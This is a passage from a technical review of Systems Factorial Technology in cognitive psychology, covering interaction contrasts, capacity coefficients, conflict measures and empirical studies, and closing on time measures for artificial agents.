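The curves differ in height because the two models have different amounts of randomness. If the combined variance is 2 per second in every condition, the SIC is −0.056 at 250 milliseconds and +0.049 at 500, compared with −0.021 and +0.068 for the Poisson model. A shallow dip is therefore not evidence against pooling. The experimenter can make the dip easier to detect by running more trials or by asking people to be more cautious, which should raise the threshold.

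### Time for seeing and moving

As noted earlier, time spent on stages such as pressing the key smears the SIC but preserves the signs of the parallel curves and the MIC. To see why, suppose that this base time, B, has density f_B, is independent of the channels' times, and has the same distribution in all four conditions. At time t the person has not responded if the base time alone exceeds t, or if it takes b and the channels then take longer than t − b:

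S_observed(t) = P(B > t) + ∫ f_B(b)·S(t − b) db

The integral runs from 0 to t. The first term is the same in every condition, so the double difference removes it:

SIC_observed(t) = ∫ f_B(b)·SIC(t − b) db

The observed SIC is a weighted average of earlier values of the true SIC, an operation called convolution. The weights are never negative, so the parallel curves keep their signs. The weights also add up to one over all base times, so the area under the curve does not change. A serial AND curve still begins negative and ends positive.

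Variation in base time makes some features harder to detect. In the three-count coactive example, base time that varies evenly over a range of 400 milliseconds reduces the depth of the dip from 0.023 to about 0.011. The parallel OR curve in the worked example is broader and all on one side of zero, so the variation flattens it less. Base time that varies evenly over a range of 200 milliseconds lowers its peak only from 0.0625 to about 0.061.

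The larger problem arises when base time depends on brightness. The observed MIC equals the true MIC plus the same double difference calculated on the mean base times. If people press the key 20 milliseconds faster when both lights are bright, but no faster when only one is, the observed MIC is 20 milliseconds too low. A serial processor could then appear to have a negative MIC. Experimenters can check for this by having people move a finger from a start button to the response key, so that movement time can be measured separately.

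People may also hurry the movement when they have taken a long time to decide. If an earlier decision always leads to an earlier response, the SIC passes through the same heights in the same order, but some parts become narrower. The parallel curves keep their signs, but the positive and negative areas of the serial AND curve can become unequal. In the worked example, shortening the time scale by a fifth after the curve crosses zero reduces the positive area from 37 to 29 milliseconds, so the MIC becomes −7 milliseconds instead of zero.

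### Wrong responses

If people sometimes give up and guess, discarding their errors removes more slow trials from the LL condition than from the others. In the earlier example of a parallel AND processor who answered "no" after one second, this changed the MIC from −42 to −16 milliseconds.

The experimenter can recover most of the lost information by keeping those trials and treating them as unfinished at one second. The four survivor functions are then correct up to that point, and the area under the SIC up to one second is −38 milliseconds. Medical researchers treat data from patients who leave a study early the same way, because they know only that those patients were alive when they left.

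In *Incorrect responses in the response time interaction contrast*, Gondan (2019) derived generalised contrasts for two kinds of guessing. In one, a guessing process races independently against the process that leads to an informed response. In the other, the person is either informed or guessing on each trial. The contrasts are related to the Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen estimators, two standard tools for survival data.

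The Kaplan–Meier estimator suits the race. At each time when an informed response occurs, it multiplies the current estimate of S(t) by:

1 − (informed responses at that time)/(trials still without a response just before it)

A guess removes a trial from later denominators but does not lower the estimate when it occurs. This works if guessing times are independent of the channels' times and the experimenter can tell guesses from informed responses. Wrong responses can reveal only the incorrect guesses, so the analysis also has to allow for correct ones.

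The Aalen–Johansen estimator gives the probability that a particular outcome, such as a correct response, has occurred by time t, while allowing for trials that end in another outcome. Suppose a person is informed on a share q of trials in every condition and guesses on the rest, with the same speed and accuracy across conditions. The guesses then cancel in the double difference, and a contrast calculated on the probability that no correct response has yet occurred equals q times the SIC for informed trials. The curve is smaller but has the right shape. If people guess more often when the lights are dim, q differs between conditions and the guesses no longer cancel.

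Errors can also come from the channels themselves, for example when someone fails to detect a dim light. Gondan discusses the limits of SFT in this case and proposes varying when each part of the stimulus appears. High could mean that a light comes on at once, and Low that it comes on slightly later. The later light is just as easy to see, so the delay can slow a channel without making it less accurate. Gondan argues that this change extends the method to imperfect accuracy.

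Onset delays can mislead if the channels are serial. If a person always checks the left light first, and the right light appears late but before that check ends, its delay has no effect on the response time. Delaying the left light then adds the same amount whether or not the right one is late, so the SIC is zero at every t and serial AND processing looks like serial OR.

Before choosing a correction, the experimenter should compare the number and timing of errors across the four conditions. If error rates and error response times are similar in every condition, the errors are consistent with participants guessing on a separate set of trials. If errors become common only when a light is dim, they suggest that participants are failing to detect it.

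### More than two channels

Applying a two-channel contrast to a system with more channels can hide how the others fit in. Yang, Fifić and Townsend extended the SIC to any number of channels in 2014 and derived predictions for serial and parallel systems under both stopping rules. One way to write the generalised contrast for n channels is:

SIC_n(t) = the sum over all conditions of (−1)^h·S_condition(t)

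Here h is the number of channels at the High level. For two channels, this is the usual SIC. For three, with Z as the third channel's time, it is:

SIC₃ = S_LLL − S_LLH − S_LHL − S_HLL + S_LHH + S_HLH + S_HHL − S_HHH

For independent parallel channels under the OR rule, the earlier factorisation still works, and SIC₃ is D_X·D_Y·D_Z. Under the AND rule, the survivor function is one minus the product of the channels' completion probabilities. Dimming a light lowers its channel's completion probability, so each of the three channels contributes a minus sign, and the "one minus" adds a fourth. The four signs cancel, so SIC₃ is again D_X·D_Y·D_Z.

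The serial OR contrast is zero because each term depends on only one channel. For serial AND, let G be the convolution of all the dimming effects. With two channels, the contrast is minus the first derivative of G. Each further channel adds another differentiation and sign change, so SIC₃ is the second derivative of G. It starts positive where G curves upwards, becomes negative around G's peak, and ends positive as G levels off.

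| Arrangement | Two channels | Three channels | Four channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel OR | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Parallel AND | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Serial OR | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Serial AND | Negative, positive | Positive, negative, positive | Negative, positive, negative, positive |

The serial AND row gives the minimum number of sign changes. Distributions with several peaks can produce more, but the positive and negative areas are always equal.

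With three channels, the sign no longer distinguishes the two parallel stopping rules. The experimenter can solve this without running more trials by taking only the trials in which one light was bright and calculating an ordinary SIC for the other two. If Z is the channel held at High, the curve is D_X·D_Y·S_ZH under the OR rule and −D_X·D_Y·(1 − S_ZH) under the AND rule, so the signs are again opposite.

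Yang, Fifić and Townsend applied their theorems to data from a short-term memory search, in which each comparison of the test item with a remembered item is a separate channel. Fifić cites this work as an example of a full factorial design with up to four remembered items. Trials where the test item is not on the list require the AND rule. On these trials, a three-item contrast that stays positive would indicate parallel comparisons, while one that goes positive, negative and then positive, with equal positive and negative areas, would indicate serial ones.

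Fific warns that analysing only these trials can make the diagnosis less accurate, because people may trade off their criteria for answering "yes" and "no". Someone reluctant to say "no" may take longer to reject a list for reasons unrelated to how they search it.

The contrast can also be too small to detect with the available sample. In the worked example, three parallel channels give a peak of only 0.016, because the contrast multiplies three effects that are each at most 0.25. With 400 trials in each of the eight conditions, the standard error at the peak is about 0.031, twice the peak itself. If each channel needed ten counts, as in the least variable case considered earlier, the peak would be about 0.37.

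## Measures of capacity and conflict

As the earlier inhibition example showed, the SIC can correctly identify parallel OR processing without revealing that one channel slows the other. Measures of workload capacity can detect this slowing because they compare two-light trials with single-light trials.

### The baseline and the two capacity coefficients

The usual baseline for this comparison is the unlimited-capacity independent parallel (UCIP) model, in which each channel has the same distribution of times whether or not the other light is on. The single-light trials are therefore enough to predict the two-light trials.

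The prediction is simplest in terms of the hazard function, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), the rate at which responses occur at time t among trials still without a response. Its integral from 0 to t is the cumulative hazard, H(t) = −ln S(t). *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding* cites a comparison of h(t) to power and H(t) to energy.

Let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for trials with one light and 12 for trials with both. Under the OR rule, the baseline predicts S₁₂ = S₁·S₂. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, H₁₂ = H₁ + H₂. The OR capacity coefficient is the observed cumulative hazard divided by this prediction:

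C_OR(t) = H₁₂(t) / [H₁(t) + H₂(t)]

In the worked example, 60.7 per cent of trials with one dim light have no response by 250 milliseconds, so H₁ and H₂ are both 0.5 and the baseline predicts an H₁₂ of 1. If 45 per cent of trials with two dim lights have no response by then, H₁₂ and C_OR are both 0.80. In that case, the person responds faster to two lights than to one, but not as fast as two unaffected channels would allow.

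Under the AND rule, the baseline multiplies cumulative distribution functions instead: F₁₂ = F₁·F₂. Here the useful quantity is the cumulative reverse hazard, K(t) = ln F(t), which is negative and rises to zero. As Little, Eidels and Fific (2015) explain in *Understanding the influence of distractors on workload capacity*, Townsend and Wenger derived the matching coefficient in 2004:

C_AND(t) = [K₁(t) + K₂(t)] / K₁₂(t)

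The prediction is now the numerator because slower responses make K more negative. By 500 milliseconds, each channel in the worked example has detected its dim light on 63.2 per cent of trials, so K₁ and K₂ are both −0.459. If the person has responded to both lights on 30 per cent of trials by then, K₁₂ is −1.204 and C_AND is 0.76.

For both coefficients, a value of 1 matches the baseline, a value below 1 indicates limited capacity, and a value above 1 indicates super capacity. The value can change during a trial. The coefficients measure accumulated hazard, which is not generally the same as speed, so a C_OR of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that each channel runs at 80 per cent of its usual rate.

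The value of the capacity coefficient does not identify the architecture either. A serial OR processor with two identical channels responds no faster to two lights than to one, so C_OR is 0.5 at every t. C_OR is also 0.5 if the worked example's channels race but each runs at half its usual speed when both lights are on. The SIC distinguishes these two cases because it is zero for the serial processor and positive for the race. In *Merging the Psychophysical Function With Response Times for Auditory Detection*, Lentz and Townsend (2022) treat capacity and architecture as separate dimensions. They note that even a serial system could reach unlimited or super capacity if it sped up enough as its load increased.

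The capacity coefficients can differ slightly from 1 even if neither channel affects the other. If a person is drowsy on half the trials and both channels then run at half speed, C_OR for two dim lights is 0.96 at 500 milliseconds and C_AND is 1.04. Variable base time also lowers C_OR and raises C_AND, because it too makes the two channels' measured times rise and fall together.

### Separating pooling from facilitation

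Coactive processing and facilitation between parallel channels can both produce super capacity and an early dip in the SIC, but their capacity changes differently over time. The table uses the earlier models in which each light alone needs two counts, which arrive at 4 per second when the light is dim. A channel's first count triples the other channel's rate in the facilitation model and stops the other channel in the inhibition model.

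| Model, with two dim lights | Early dip in SIC | C_OR at 10 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 250 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent race | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coactive | Yes | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Race with facilitation | Yes | 1.17 | 1.57 | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| Race with inhibition | No | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Pooling speeds responses from the start, because one count from each light is enough for a response. Facilitation has no effect until one channel has produced a count, so its capacity coefficient starts near 1 and rises. If both channels ran faster whenever both lights were on, capacity would be high from the start, but the SIC would have no dip.

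The difference in timing is harder to see in real data because only 5 or 6 per cent of trials in either model have a response by 50 milliseconds, and variable base time further blurs the early part of the curve. Facilitation that acted faster would also look more like pooling.

### Miller's race inequality

In 1982, Jeff Miller proposed a limit on how fast a race between two channels can be. In a race, a response by time t requires at least one channel to have finished. The probability that at least one of two events has occurred cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so:

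F₁₂(t) ≤ F₁(t) + F₂(t)

The inequality holds whatever the correlation between the channels' times, so it is more general than the UCIP baseline. It still assumes context invariance, meaning that each channel's times have the same distribution whether it operates alone or with other channels.

Lentz and Townsend note that people often violate the inequality when a sound accompanies a light, and that a violation requires a very high level of super capacity. The required level depends on the time. For two identical channels, C_OR must exceed 1.58 when each has finished on 40 per cent of trials, but only 1.06 when each has finished on 10 per cent. Once each has finished on half the trials, the two proportions sum to at least 1, so no violation is possible.

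Miller took violations as support for pooling, but the facilitation model also violates the inequality. By 100 milliseconds, each dim light alone has produced a response on 6.2 per cent of trials, so the limit is 12.3 per cent. The coactive model reaches 19.1 per cent. The facilitation model reaches 20.1 per cent, although its channels have separate thresholds.

Townsend and Nozawa showed in 1997 that a serial system can also violate the inequality if the single-target displays contain a distractor. Suppose a person always checks both positions in turn, and takes 100 milliseconds to identify a target and 300 to identify a distractor. Two targets take 200 milliseconds, while one target and one distractor take 400. By 250 milliseconds, the person has responded to every two-target display and to no single-target display.

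Data that satisfy the inequality do not rule out pooling either. Lentz and Townsend found only small gains when people heard two tones instead of one. They propose that the tones combine into a single loudness that is less than the sum of the two separate loudnesses.

### Channels that favour different responses

A distractor may also be evidence for the opposite response. In the version of the Stroop task described earlier, people say "yes" if either a word's meaning or its colour is red. When the word RED appears in green ink, its meaning is evidence for "yes" and its colour is evidence for "no". In *How Do Information Processing Systems Deal with Conflicting Information?*, Little, Eidels and colleagues (2018) adapt a definition from game theory, under which two parties conflict if one could have done better had the other acted differently. This definition would also cover opposed drives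 within an agent.

Let A be the word RED, B red ink, X the word GREEN and Y green ink. AB is then RED in red, AY is RED in green, and XB is GREEN in red. The resilience function has the same form as C_OR, but its single-target displays contain conflict:

R(t) = H_AB(t) / [H_AY(t) + H_XB(t)]

A parallel OR processor responds to AY as soon as the word channel finishes, regardless of the ink, so R is still 1. A serial OR processor sometimes checks the ink first and then has to read the word, so its R depends on how long green takes to identify.

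Suppose a serial processor is equally likely to start with either feature, and the time it takes to identify each one is exponentially distributed, averaging 250 milliseconds for red. At 500 milliseconds, R is 0.61 if green averages 125 milliseconds and 1.25 if green averages 1,000 milliseconds. If green averages 500 milliseconds, R is 1 at every t, so the serial processor matches the parallel baseline.

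Little and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by using a High and a Low level of the conflicting feature. High green is easy to identify, and Low green is hard. They first took the difference between the two resilience functions, R_H(t) − R_L(t). Their later conflict contrast function (CCF) does not need the AB trials:

CCF(t) = [H_AYL(t) − H_AYH(t)] + [H_XLB(t) − H_XHB(t)]

For a parallel OR processor, the level of the conflicting feature makes no difference, so the CCF is zero. A serial processor finishes processing a High green faster than a Low green, so H_AYH is larger than H_AYL and the CCF is negative. In the example, if High green takes 125 milliseconds on average and Low green takes 500, the CCF is −1.28 at 500 milliseconds.

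A coactive processor shows the opposite effect because a clear green subtracts more evidence from the pool. Suppose red adds evidence at 6 units per second, and green removes 3 if it is clear or 1 if it is faint. If the threshold is 1 unit, the average response takes 333 milliseconds when green is clear and 200 when it is faint, so the CCF is positive.

| Arrangement | C_OR | C_AND | R | CCF and resilience difference |
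|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel OR | 1 | Not applicable | 1 | Zero |
| Serial OR | Below 1 | Not applicable | Any | Negative |
| Coactive | Above 1 | Above 1 | Above 1 | Positive |
| Parallel AND | Below 1 | 1 | Any | Negative |
| Serial AND | Below 1 | Below 1 | Any | Negative |

These predictions require context invariance. They also require participants to identify High green faster than Low green. The experimenter has to check this separately from the conflict trials, because the order of response times on those trials depends on the architecture.

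### Testing resilience and conflict

Houpt and Little (2016), in *Statistical analyses of the resilience function*, adapted a test that Houpt and Townsend had developed for capacity. It estimates H(t) by adding, at each correct response, one divided by the number of trials still without a response. Wrong responses reduce later counts but add nothing themselves. The variance of the estimate is the sum of the squares of the same fractions. If the parallel OR model is true, the following statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution:

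z = (H_AB − H_AY − H_XB) / √(Var H_AB + Var H_AY + Var H_XB)

Houpt and Little calculate the test statistic once, at the longest response time, to use as much data as possible. In their simulations with exponential channels, the test detected almost every parallel AND or serial AND processor with 80 trials per condition, but only 55 per cent of serial OR processors even with 150 trials. A serial OR processor can have an R close to 1, so a non-significant result is weak evidence for parallel processing.

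The test for the CCF divides the four-term contrast by its standard error in the same way. The printed formula for this test reverses the sign of the CCF, but the reported results keep the original sign, so anyone programming the test should check the sign.

Houpt and Little applied the CCF test to data from two earlier experiments with four people each. One used the lamp task, and the other used colour squares that varied in brightness and saturation. Psychologists generally regard a lamp's base and top as separable features, and brightness and saturation as integral ones that people perceive as a whole.

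| Stimuli | CCF statistic for each person | SIC and MIC results |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps | −5.96, −7.20, −3.65, −1.33 | Serial AND for all four |
| Colour squares | 11.19, 6.39, 9.59, 6.02 | Coactive for three, unclear for one |

Every value except −1.33 is significant. The SIC and MIC came from lamps and squares in the category that required both features, and the CCF came from the stimuli in the category where either one was enough. Their agreement therefore does not come from analysing the same trials twice. None of the colour-square SICs had a significant early dip, so the coactive diagnoses relied on positive SICs or MICs in a task that ruled out the OR rule. The CCF gave much clearer evidence of pooling.

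The two measures gave conflicting results when Little and colleagues reanalysed the Stroop data from five people. The SIC for RED in red had indicated parallel OR processing, but the CCF was negative for all five. Little and colleagues suggest that people change their architecture or stopping rule when they detect conflict, but caution that they reached this explanation after seeing the data. Alternatively, context invariance may have failed. If a faint green word held people's attention and slowed their detection of the red ink, the CCF could be negative even though they processed both features in parallel.

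## What the method has found in people

The most direct way to validate SFT is to make people process items in a known way and check whether the contrasts identify it. A project page from Townsend's laboratory at Indiana University describes search experiments that varied how closely each item resembled the target. When the experimenters presented the items one after another, which forces serial processing, the effects of similarity were additive, as SFT predicts. Additivity can also occur because a factor is too weak to reveal an interaction, but that is less likely here because the same kind of factor gave a positive MIC in the main version of the task.

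The trackball study tested the opposite case, in which people visibly adjusted two features at once. Of the 20 data sets that kept the predicted order of response times, SFT's diagnosis was consistent with the task in nine and inconsistent with it in one. The other ten were inconclusive.

### Colours and lines

In *Information-Processing Architectures in Multidimensional Classification* (2008), Fific, Nosofsky and Townsend tested SFT on two kinds of stimulus that psychologists already believed people process differently, to see whether it would find the difference. They did not tell people how to process the stimuli.

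That belief came from tasks in which people name one feature while another, irrelevant one varies. Variation in the irrelevant feature slows people down when the two features are integral, such as brightness and saturation, but not when they are separable, such as shape and colour. Fific and colleagues expected people to pool evidence from integral features but not from separable ones.

In the separable experiment, seven people classified displays containing a red patch, with one of three saturation levels, and a vertical line in one of three positions. A display belonged to category B if its red was the most saturated or its line was farthest to the left, and otherwise to category A, so people had to use both features to answer "A" correctly. The four category A displays supplied the HH, HL, LH and LL conditions, where Low means close to the category boundary. In the integral experiment,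 eight people followed the same kind of rule for single patches of red that varied in saturation and brightness.

Everyone saw the full set of stimuli and the rule before starting. Each person then did five sessions of 744 trials. Fific and colleagues discarded the first session, which left roughly 370 trials per condition. The table gives the result for each person.

| Person | Errors on LL | p-value for MIC | Diagnosis |
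|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 12% | 0.33 | Serial AND |
| Line 2 | 4% | 0.75 | Serial AND |
| Line 3 | 7% | 0.39 | Serial AND |
| Line 4 | 39% | 0.01 (negative) | Parallel AND |
| Line 5 | 27% | 0.85 | Serial AND |
| Line 6 | 6% | 0.08 (negative) | Parallel AND, weakly |
| Line 7 | 10% | 0.66 | Serial AND |
| Colour 1 | 31% | 0.44 | None clear |
| Colour 2 | 4% | < 0.001 (positive) | Coactive |
| Colour 3 | 11% | < 0.001 (positive) | Coactive |
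| Colour 4 | 16% | < 0.001 (positive) | Coactive |
| Colour 5 | 17% | < 0.001 (positive) | Coactive |
| Colour 6 | 39% | 0.006 (positive) | Coactive |
| Colour 7 | 9% | 0.001 (positive) | Coactive |
| Colour 8 | 23% | < 0.001 (positive) | Coactive |

The MIC was significantly positive for seven of the eight people who saw colours alone and for none of the seven who saw a colour and a line. If the stimuli made no difference, a split this uneven in the expected direction would occur about once in 800 experiments. The seven people with positive MICs also had SICs with the early dip and larger positive part that pooling predicts. The later colour-square experiment described in the previous section gave similar results.

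This is good evidence that SFT can detect a difference between the two kinds of stimulus, but weaker evidence that it can tell serial from parallel processing, because either result would have counted as a success for the colour and line. The task also required both features, so a parallel system with shared capacity could have produced the five serial results. Fific and colleagues tried an OR version in pilot work, but could not find stimuli that separated the speeds of all four conditions.

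They also judged the SICs by eye, because the D+ and D− test did not yet exist. They acknowledge that the curves of Line 1, Line 3 and Line 5 leaned slightly positive. Line 4's MIC was negative in early sessions and close to zero in later ones. This person may have switched from parallel to serial processing with practice, but made so many errors on LL that the change is hard to interpret.

Errors may also explain Colour 1's result. Fific and colleagues simulated people who gather noisy evidence and sometimes reach the wrong answer. In the simulated serial system, the MIC stayed within about 2 milliseconds of zero even when 40 per cent of LL responses were wrong, and in the parallel system it stayed negative. When evidence from the two features was pooled, the MIC depended on how the simulation treated samples in which the features pointed to different categories. If these samples left the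 pool unchanged, the MIC fell from about 75 milliseconds with 7 per cent errors to about zero with 29 per cent. If they counted as evidence for category B, the MIC was still 57 milliseconds with 40 per cent errors. Colour 6 made more errors than Colour 1 but still had a positive MIC, so a high error rate does not remove the positive MIC in everyone.

Selective influence is harder to defend for the colours than for the colour and line, because how bright a red looks can depend on how saturated it is. Fific and colleagues asked 35 other people to rate how similar the colours looked, and the ratings placed the colours roughly on the intended grid. They also used two sets of colours, which gave the same pattern. Neither check shows that saturation had no effect on the time needed to judge brightness.

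Even a correct diagnosis of "coactive" is consistent with several mechanisms. Parallel channels that help each other can produce the same curve, as the earlier facilitation example showed. A model in which people compare each colour with remembered examples from the two categories can also produce it. In preliminary simulations, Fific and colleagues found that this model gave the coactive pattern over a wide range of settings.

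### Search, grouping and memory

Most early SFT studies of visual search pointed to parallel processing. Fifić, Townsend and Eidels (2008), in *Studying visual search using systems factorial methodology with target–distractor similarity*, describe the evidence from small displays as decisive. Glavan and Houpt later found positive SICs when people searched for a single feature, which is consistent with the earlier findings.

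The results were less clear when similarity was the factor. In the main experiments on the Indiana University project page, both contrasts were positive overall, but the curves matched neither standard serial nor standard parallel processing. When the experimenters made the items look less alike, the effects became additive. The researchers then fitted models in which the items interact, or in which people mix serial and parallel search. Serial and parallel versions both fitted well under particular assumptions. SFT had ruled out the standard models but had not identified a replacement. The effect of changing the items suggests that no single architecture describes all visual search.

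In a study of perceptual grouping, *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups*, Johansson and Ulrich (2024) concluded that people process groups formed by spacing and groups formed by brightness serially. People see a grid of squares as rows or columns if the squares in each row or column are closer together or have the same brightness. They usually detect groups formed by spacing faster, and Johansson and Ulrich asked whether this is because the visual system analyses spacing first.

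In Johansson and Ulrich's first experiment, 54 people judged the direction of one kind of group while the other kind agreed with it, conflicted with it or was absent. The effect of the other kind depended on which kind people were judging, and Johansson and Ulrich interpret this as evidence that people process the two kinds in sequence. Their second experiment used the double factorial design, and either kind of group was enough to determine the answer. The SIC, the MIC, workload capacity and Miller's inequality together indicated serial OR processing.

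Together, these measures are more convincing than a flat SIC alone, because a serial OR processor should also have low capacity. But the serial OR result is hard to reconcile with a fixed order. If people always analysed spacing first and stopped there, changing the brightness cue would have no effect on trials with both cues. The survivor functions for its High and Low levels would be the same, which would make the standard check ambiguous. For both factors to affect response times under serial OR processing, people must start with brightness on at least some trials.

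Johansson and Ulrich also found a subset of participants with atypical results, which they treat as a hint of individual differences. Howard, Eidels and colleagues (2020) report a similar split in *Investigating the processing architecture in memory intersection problems*. They studied memory problems that require two cues, such as thinking of an animal that is both striped and African. People used the two cues in parallel when they had to recall an answer freely, which contradicted two recent publications. When they only had to recognise an answer, most still used the cues in parallel, but a minority used them in series.

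People who process in parallel can also have flat curves if they complete too few trials, but Howard and colleagues describe their serial subset as reliable. The best evidence for such a subset would be that the same people were classified as serial again in a second set of sessions, or that another measure, such as capacity, separated them from the rest.

### Faces

Psychologists often call face perception holistic, but they use the term to mean several things, including pooled evidence, parallel processing and an inability to ignore part of a face. SFT can distinguish some of these, and its results have varied with the faces and the task.

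*Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (Cheng and Little, 2025) reviews earlier studies of faces. In 2010, Fifić and Townsend had people classify drawn faces by the distance between the eyes and the position of the lips. When either feature was enough, people mostly followed the parallel OR pattern. When both were necessary, there was some evidence of pooling. Yang and colleagues used an OR task with similar features and found parallel processing for faces of people's own race and serial OR processing for faces of another race. An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues used faces made by blending photographs, and the task required both halves of the face. They found no pooling, and in the best model, people processed the halves in series on some trials and in parallel on others.

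In the 2025 study, Cheng and Little returned to drawn faces to see whether the type of face explained the difference. They first confirmed that their faces produced a standard sign of holistic perception. Thirty-six people judged whether one half of a face had changed while trying to ignore the other half. The ignored half affected their accuracy more when the two halves were aligned than when they were offset.

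In the SFT experiment, people sorted nine faces into two categories, one of which required both wide-set eyes and lips close to the nose. Twelve people began and eight completed all eight sessions, four with aligned faces and four with offset ones. Each face appeared 350 times after the practice session. All eight people's survivor functions passed every part of the standard check. If people process aligned faces holistically in the strong sense, the SICs for those faces should show pooling, and the SICs for offset faces should not.

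The MICs below are calculated from each person's mean response times on correct trials. The p-values come from an ANOVA that also accounts for session, so they do not follow exactly from those means.

| Person | MIC (ms) | p for MIC | p for D+ | p for D− | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned 1 | +108 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.89 | Serial–parallel mixture |
| Aligned 2 | +13 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.20 | Serial–parallel mixture |
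| Aligned 3 | −7 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Serial–parallel mixture |
| Aligned 4 | +60 | 0.91 | 0.003 | 0.003 | Serial |
| Offset 1 | +18 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.008 | Serial |
| Offset 2 | +7 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.24 | Serial–parallel mixture |
| Offset 3 | +62 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Serial |
| Offset 4 | +178 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.94 | Serial–parallel mixture |

Under the decision rule given earlier, only two people have a clear diagnosis. Aligned 4's results fit serial AND processing. Offset 4 has a positive SIC and MIC, which indicates pooling because the task rules out an OR strategy. Offset 4 saw the split faces, so this result is the reverse of the prediction. Four of the others had no significant results. Cheng and Little interpret several of these as serial, but a non-significant MIC is weak support for that when even Offset 3's MIC of +62 milliseconds was not significant.

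Aligned 1's results are harder to interpret. Cheng and Little write that only Offset 4 had a significant interaction, yet their table gives p = 0.01 for Aligned 1, whose MIC was large and positive. This person also got 42 per cent of LL trials wrong and put one face from the other category in the wrong group 80 per cent of the time. With that many mistakes, they may not have been using the intended rule, so the task no longer rules out an OR strategy.

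The faces in the other category gave a further test, similar to the conflict contrast. If people pool evidence, they should, for example, be faster to reject a face whose eyes are too close together when its lips are also close to the boundary. Aligned 1, Aligned 3 and Offset 4 showed this pattern for both features. Aligned 2 and Aligned 4 showed it for one feature and the opposite for the other, a combination that none of the standard models predicts.

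Cheng and Little then fitted models to each person's correct and wrong responses together. A mixture of serial and parallel trials fitted best for five people, and a serial model that allowed for some stray responses fitted best for the other three. Pooling did not fit best for anyone. But the mixture does not easily explain Offset 4's positive MIC, because a fixed mixture of serial AND and parallel AND processing should not produce one when responses are accurate. Errors may account for some of the difference, since Offset 4 got 18 per cent of LL trials wrong.

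The study also complicates the 2008 validation, which assumed that people pool evidence from integral features. Cheng and Little asked a separate group to rate how similar the faces looked. The ratings fitted straight-line distances better than distances found by adding the difference in eyes to the difference in lips, a pattern psychologists take as a sign of integral features. By that measure the eyes and lips were integral, like the colours, but most people showed no clear sign of pooling them. Either people do not always pool evidence from integral features, or the experiment was too insensitive to detect it. There were too few people (four per condition) and too many unclear curves to tell which.

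### Choices without a correct answer

All the tasks described so far have a correct answer, but in valued choice, such as deciding whether to buy a phone, the answer depends on what the person wants. Cooper and Hawkins (2021) set out to extend SFT to such decisions in *Discriminating between decision strategies in preferential choice*.

Cooper and Hawkins use SFT's terms to classify strategies for combining attributes. A shopper might consider price and then battery life, consider both at once, or combine them early into a single overall value, which corresponds to coactive processing. The shopper might also decide on partial information or consider every attribute first. Their conference abstract describes a plan to test this classification with SFT but reports no results, so it does not establish how people combine attributes or whether selective influence held.

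Selective influence is harder to achieve here than in the light task. Shoppers should accept a price more quickly the further it falls below their limit, but that limit may depend on battery life, since someone may be willing to pay more for a phone that lasts two days. Battery life would then affect how long the price takes to judge, as happens in the lamp task when the category boundary is slanted.

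Preferences also affect which trials the experimenter can use. If people accept nearly all HH phones but only half of the LL ones, a contrast calculated from acceptances includes almost all the HH trials but only a selected half of the LL trials. The experimenter can't correct this by discarding errors, because rejecting a phone is not an error. Keeping every option well within the range a person accepts would help, but High and Low must still differ enough to change response times.

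Other researchers have used response times to study value-based choice without SFT. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* infers people's strategies from their choices and then checks whether their response times are consistent with those strategies. One strategy, take-the-best, chooses by the most important attribute on which the options differ. When the options tie on an attribute, people using take-the-best have to move to the next most important one, so ties should complicate this strategy and no other. The response times strongly supported the classification. This approach can show that people use less information, but differences in average time between groups do not show whether people processed the attributes they used together or one at a time.

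*A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices* compares serial and parallel versions of a model in which two systems, such as an intuitive one and a deliberative one, drive a decision. In the serial version, when both systems favour the same option, people should choose it faster than the other option if the first system favours it more strongly. If the second system favours it more strongly, they should choose the other option faster, because most choices of that option happen early, before the second system takes over. The prediction therefore depends on the strength of each system as well as their order. The basic SIC predictions do not require the experimenter to know such strengths, which is the main attraction of applying SFT to preferences.

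That attraction depends on whether researchers can trust the diagnosis when nobody knows the true architecture. The evidence from perception supports trusting a large change in the SIC between two conditions, as with the colours and lines, more than the label given to one person's curve. An experiment on preferences could include two such conditions. In one, the experimenter could show the price and hide it before revealing the battery life, so that people had to take in the attributes one at a time. In the other, both attributes would be visible together. If the same people gave a serial result in the first condition and a different result in the second, it would be much harder to attribute the second result to weak factors or too few trials.

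## Choosing a time measure for an artificial agent

SFT starts from response times, but many artificial agents do not have useful ones. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of calculation in every forward pass (one trip of the input through all the layers), whether the input is easy or hard. *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with people, whose reaction times vary from about 0.2 to 10 seconds depending on the stimulus and the task.

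If an experimenter ran the double factorial design on such a network and timed its forward passes, the four survivor functions would differ only because of chance delays in the computer. The SIC would therefore be flat and the MIC would be zero. This is the serial OR pattern, and it would appear regardless of how the network combined its inputs. The standard check would reveal the problem, because dimming a light would not slow the response.

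The experimenter therefore needs another quantity to use as the time measure in place of response time. It has to vary from trial to trial, reflect the computation that leads to the answer, and take enough different values to trace a curve.

| Time measure | Varies by trial | Reflects the computation behind the answer | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit layer | Yes, if the network can stop early | Yes, because later layers do not run | 7 in the study below |
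| Recurrent cycles to a threshold | Yes | Yes, if the network answers on reaching the threshold | 5 to 80 cycles in the studies below |
| Environment steps before commitment | Yes | Partly, because the choice may come before the action that reveals it | Depends on the environment |
| Reasoning tokens | Yes, unless the model answers without reasoning | Disputed | A handful to thousands |

### Exit layers and recurrent cycles

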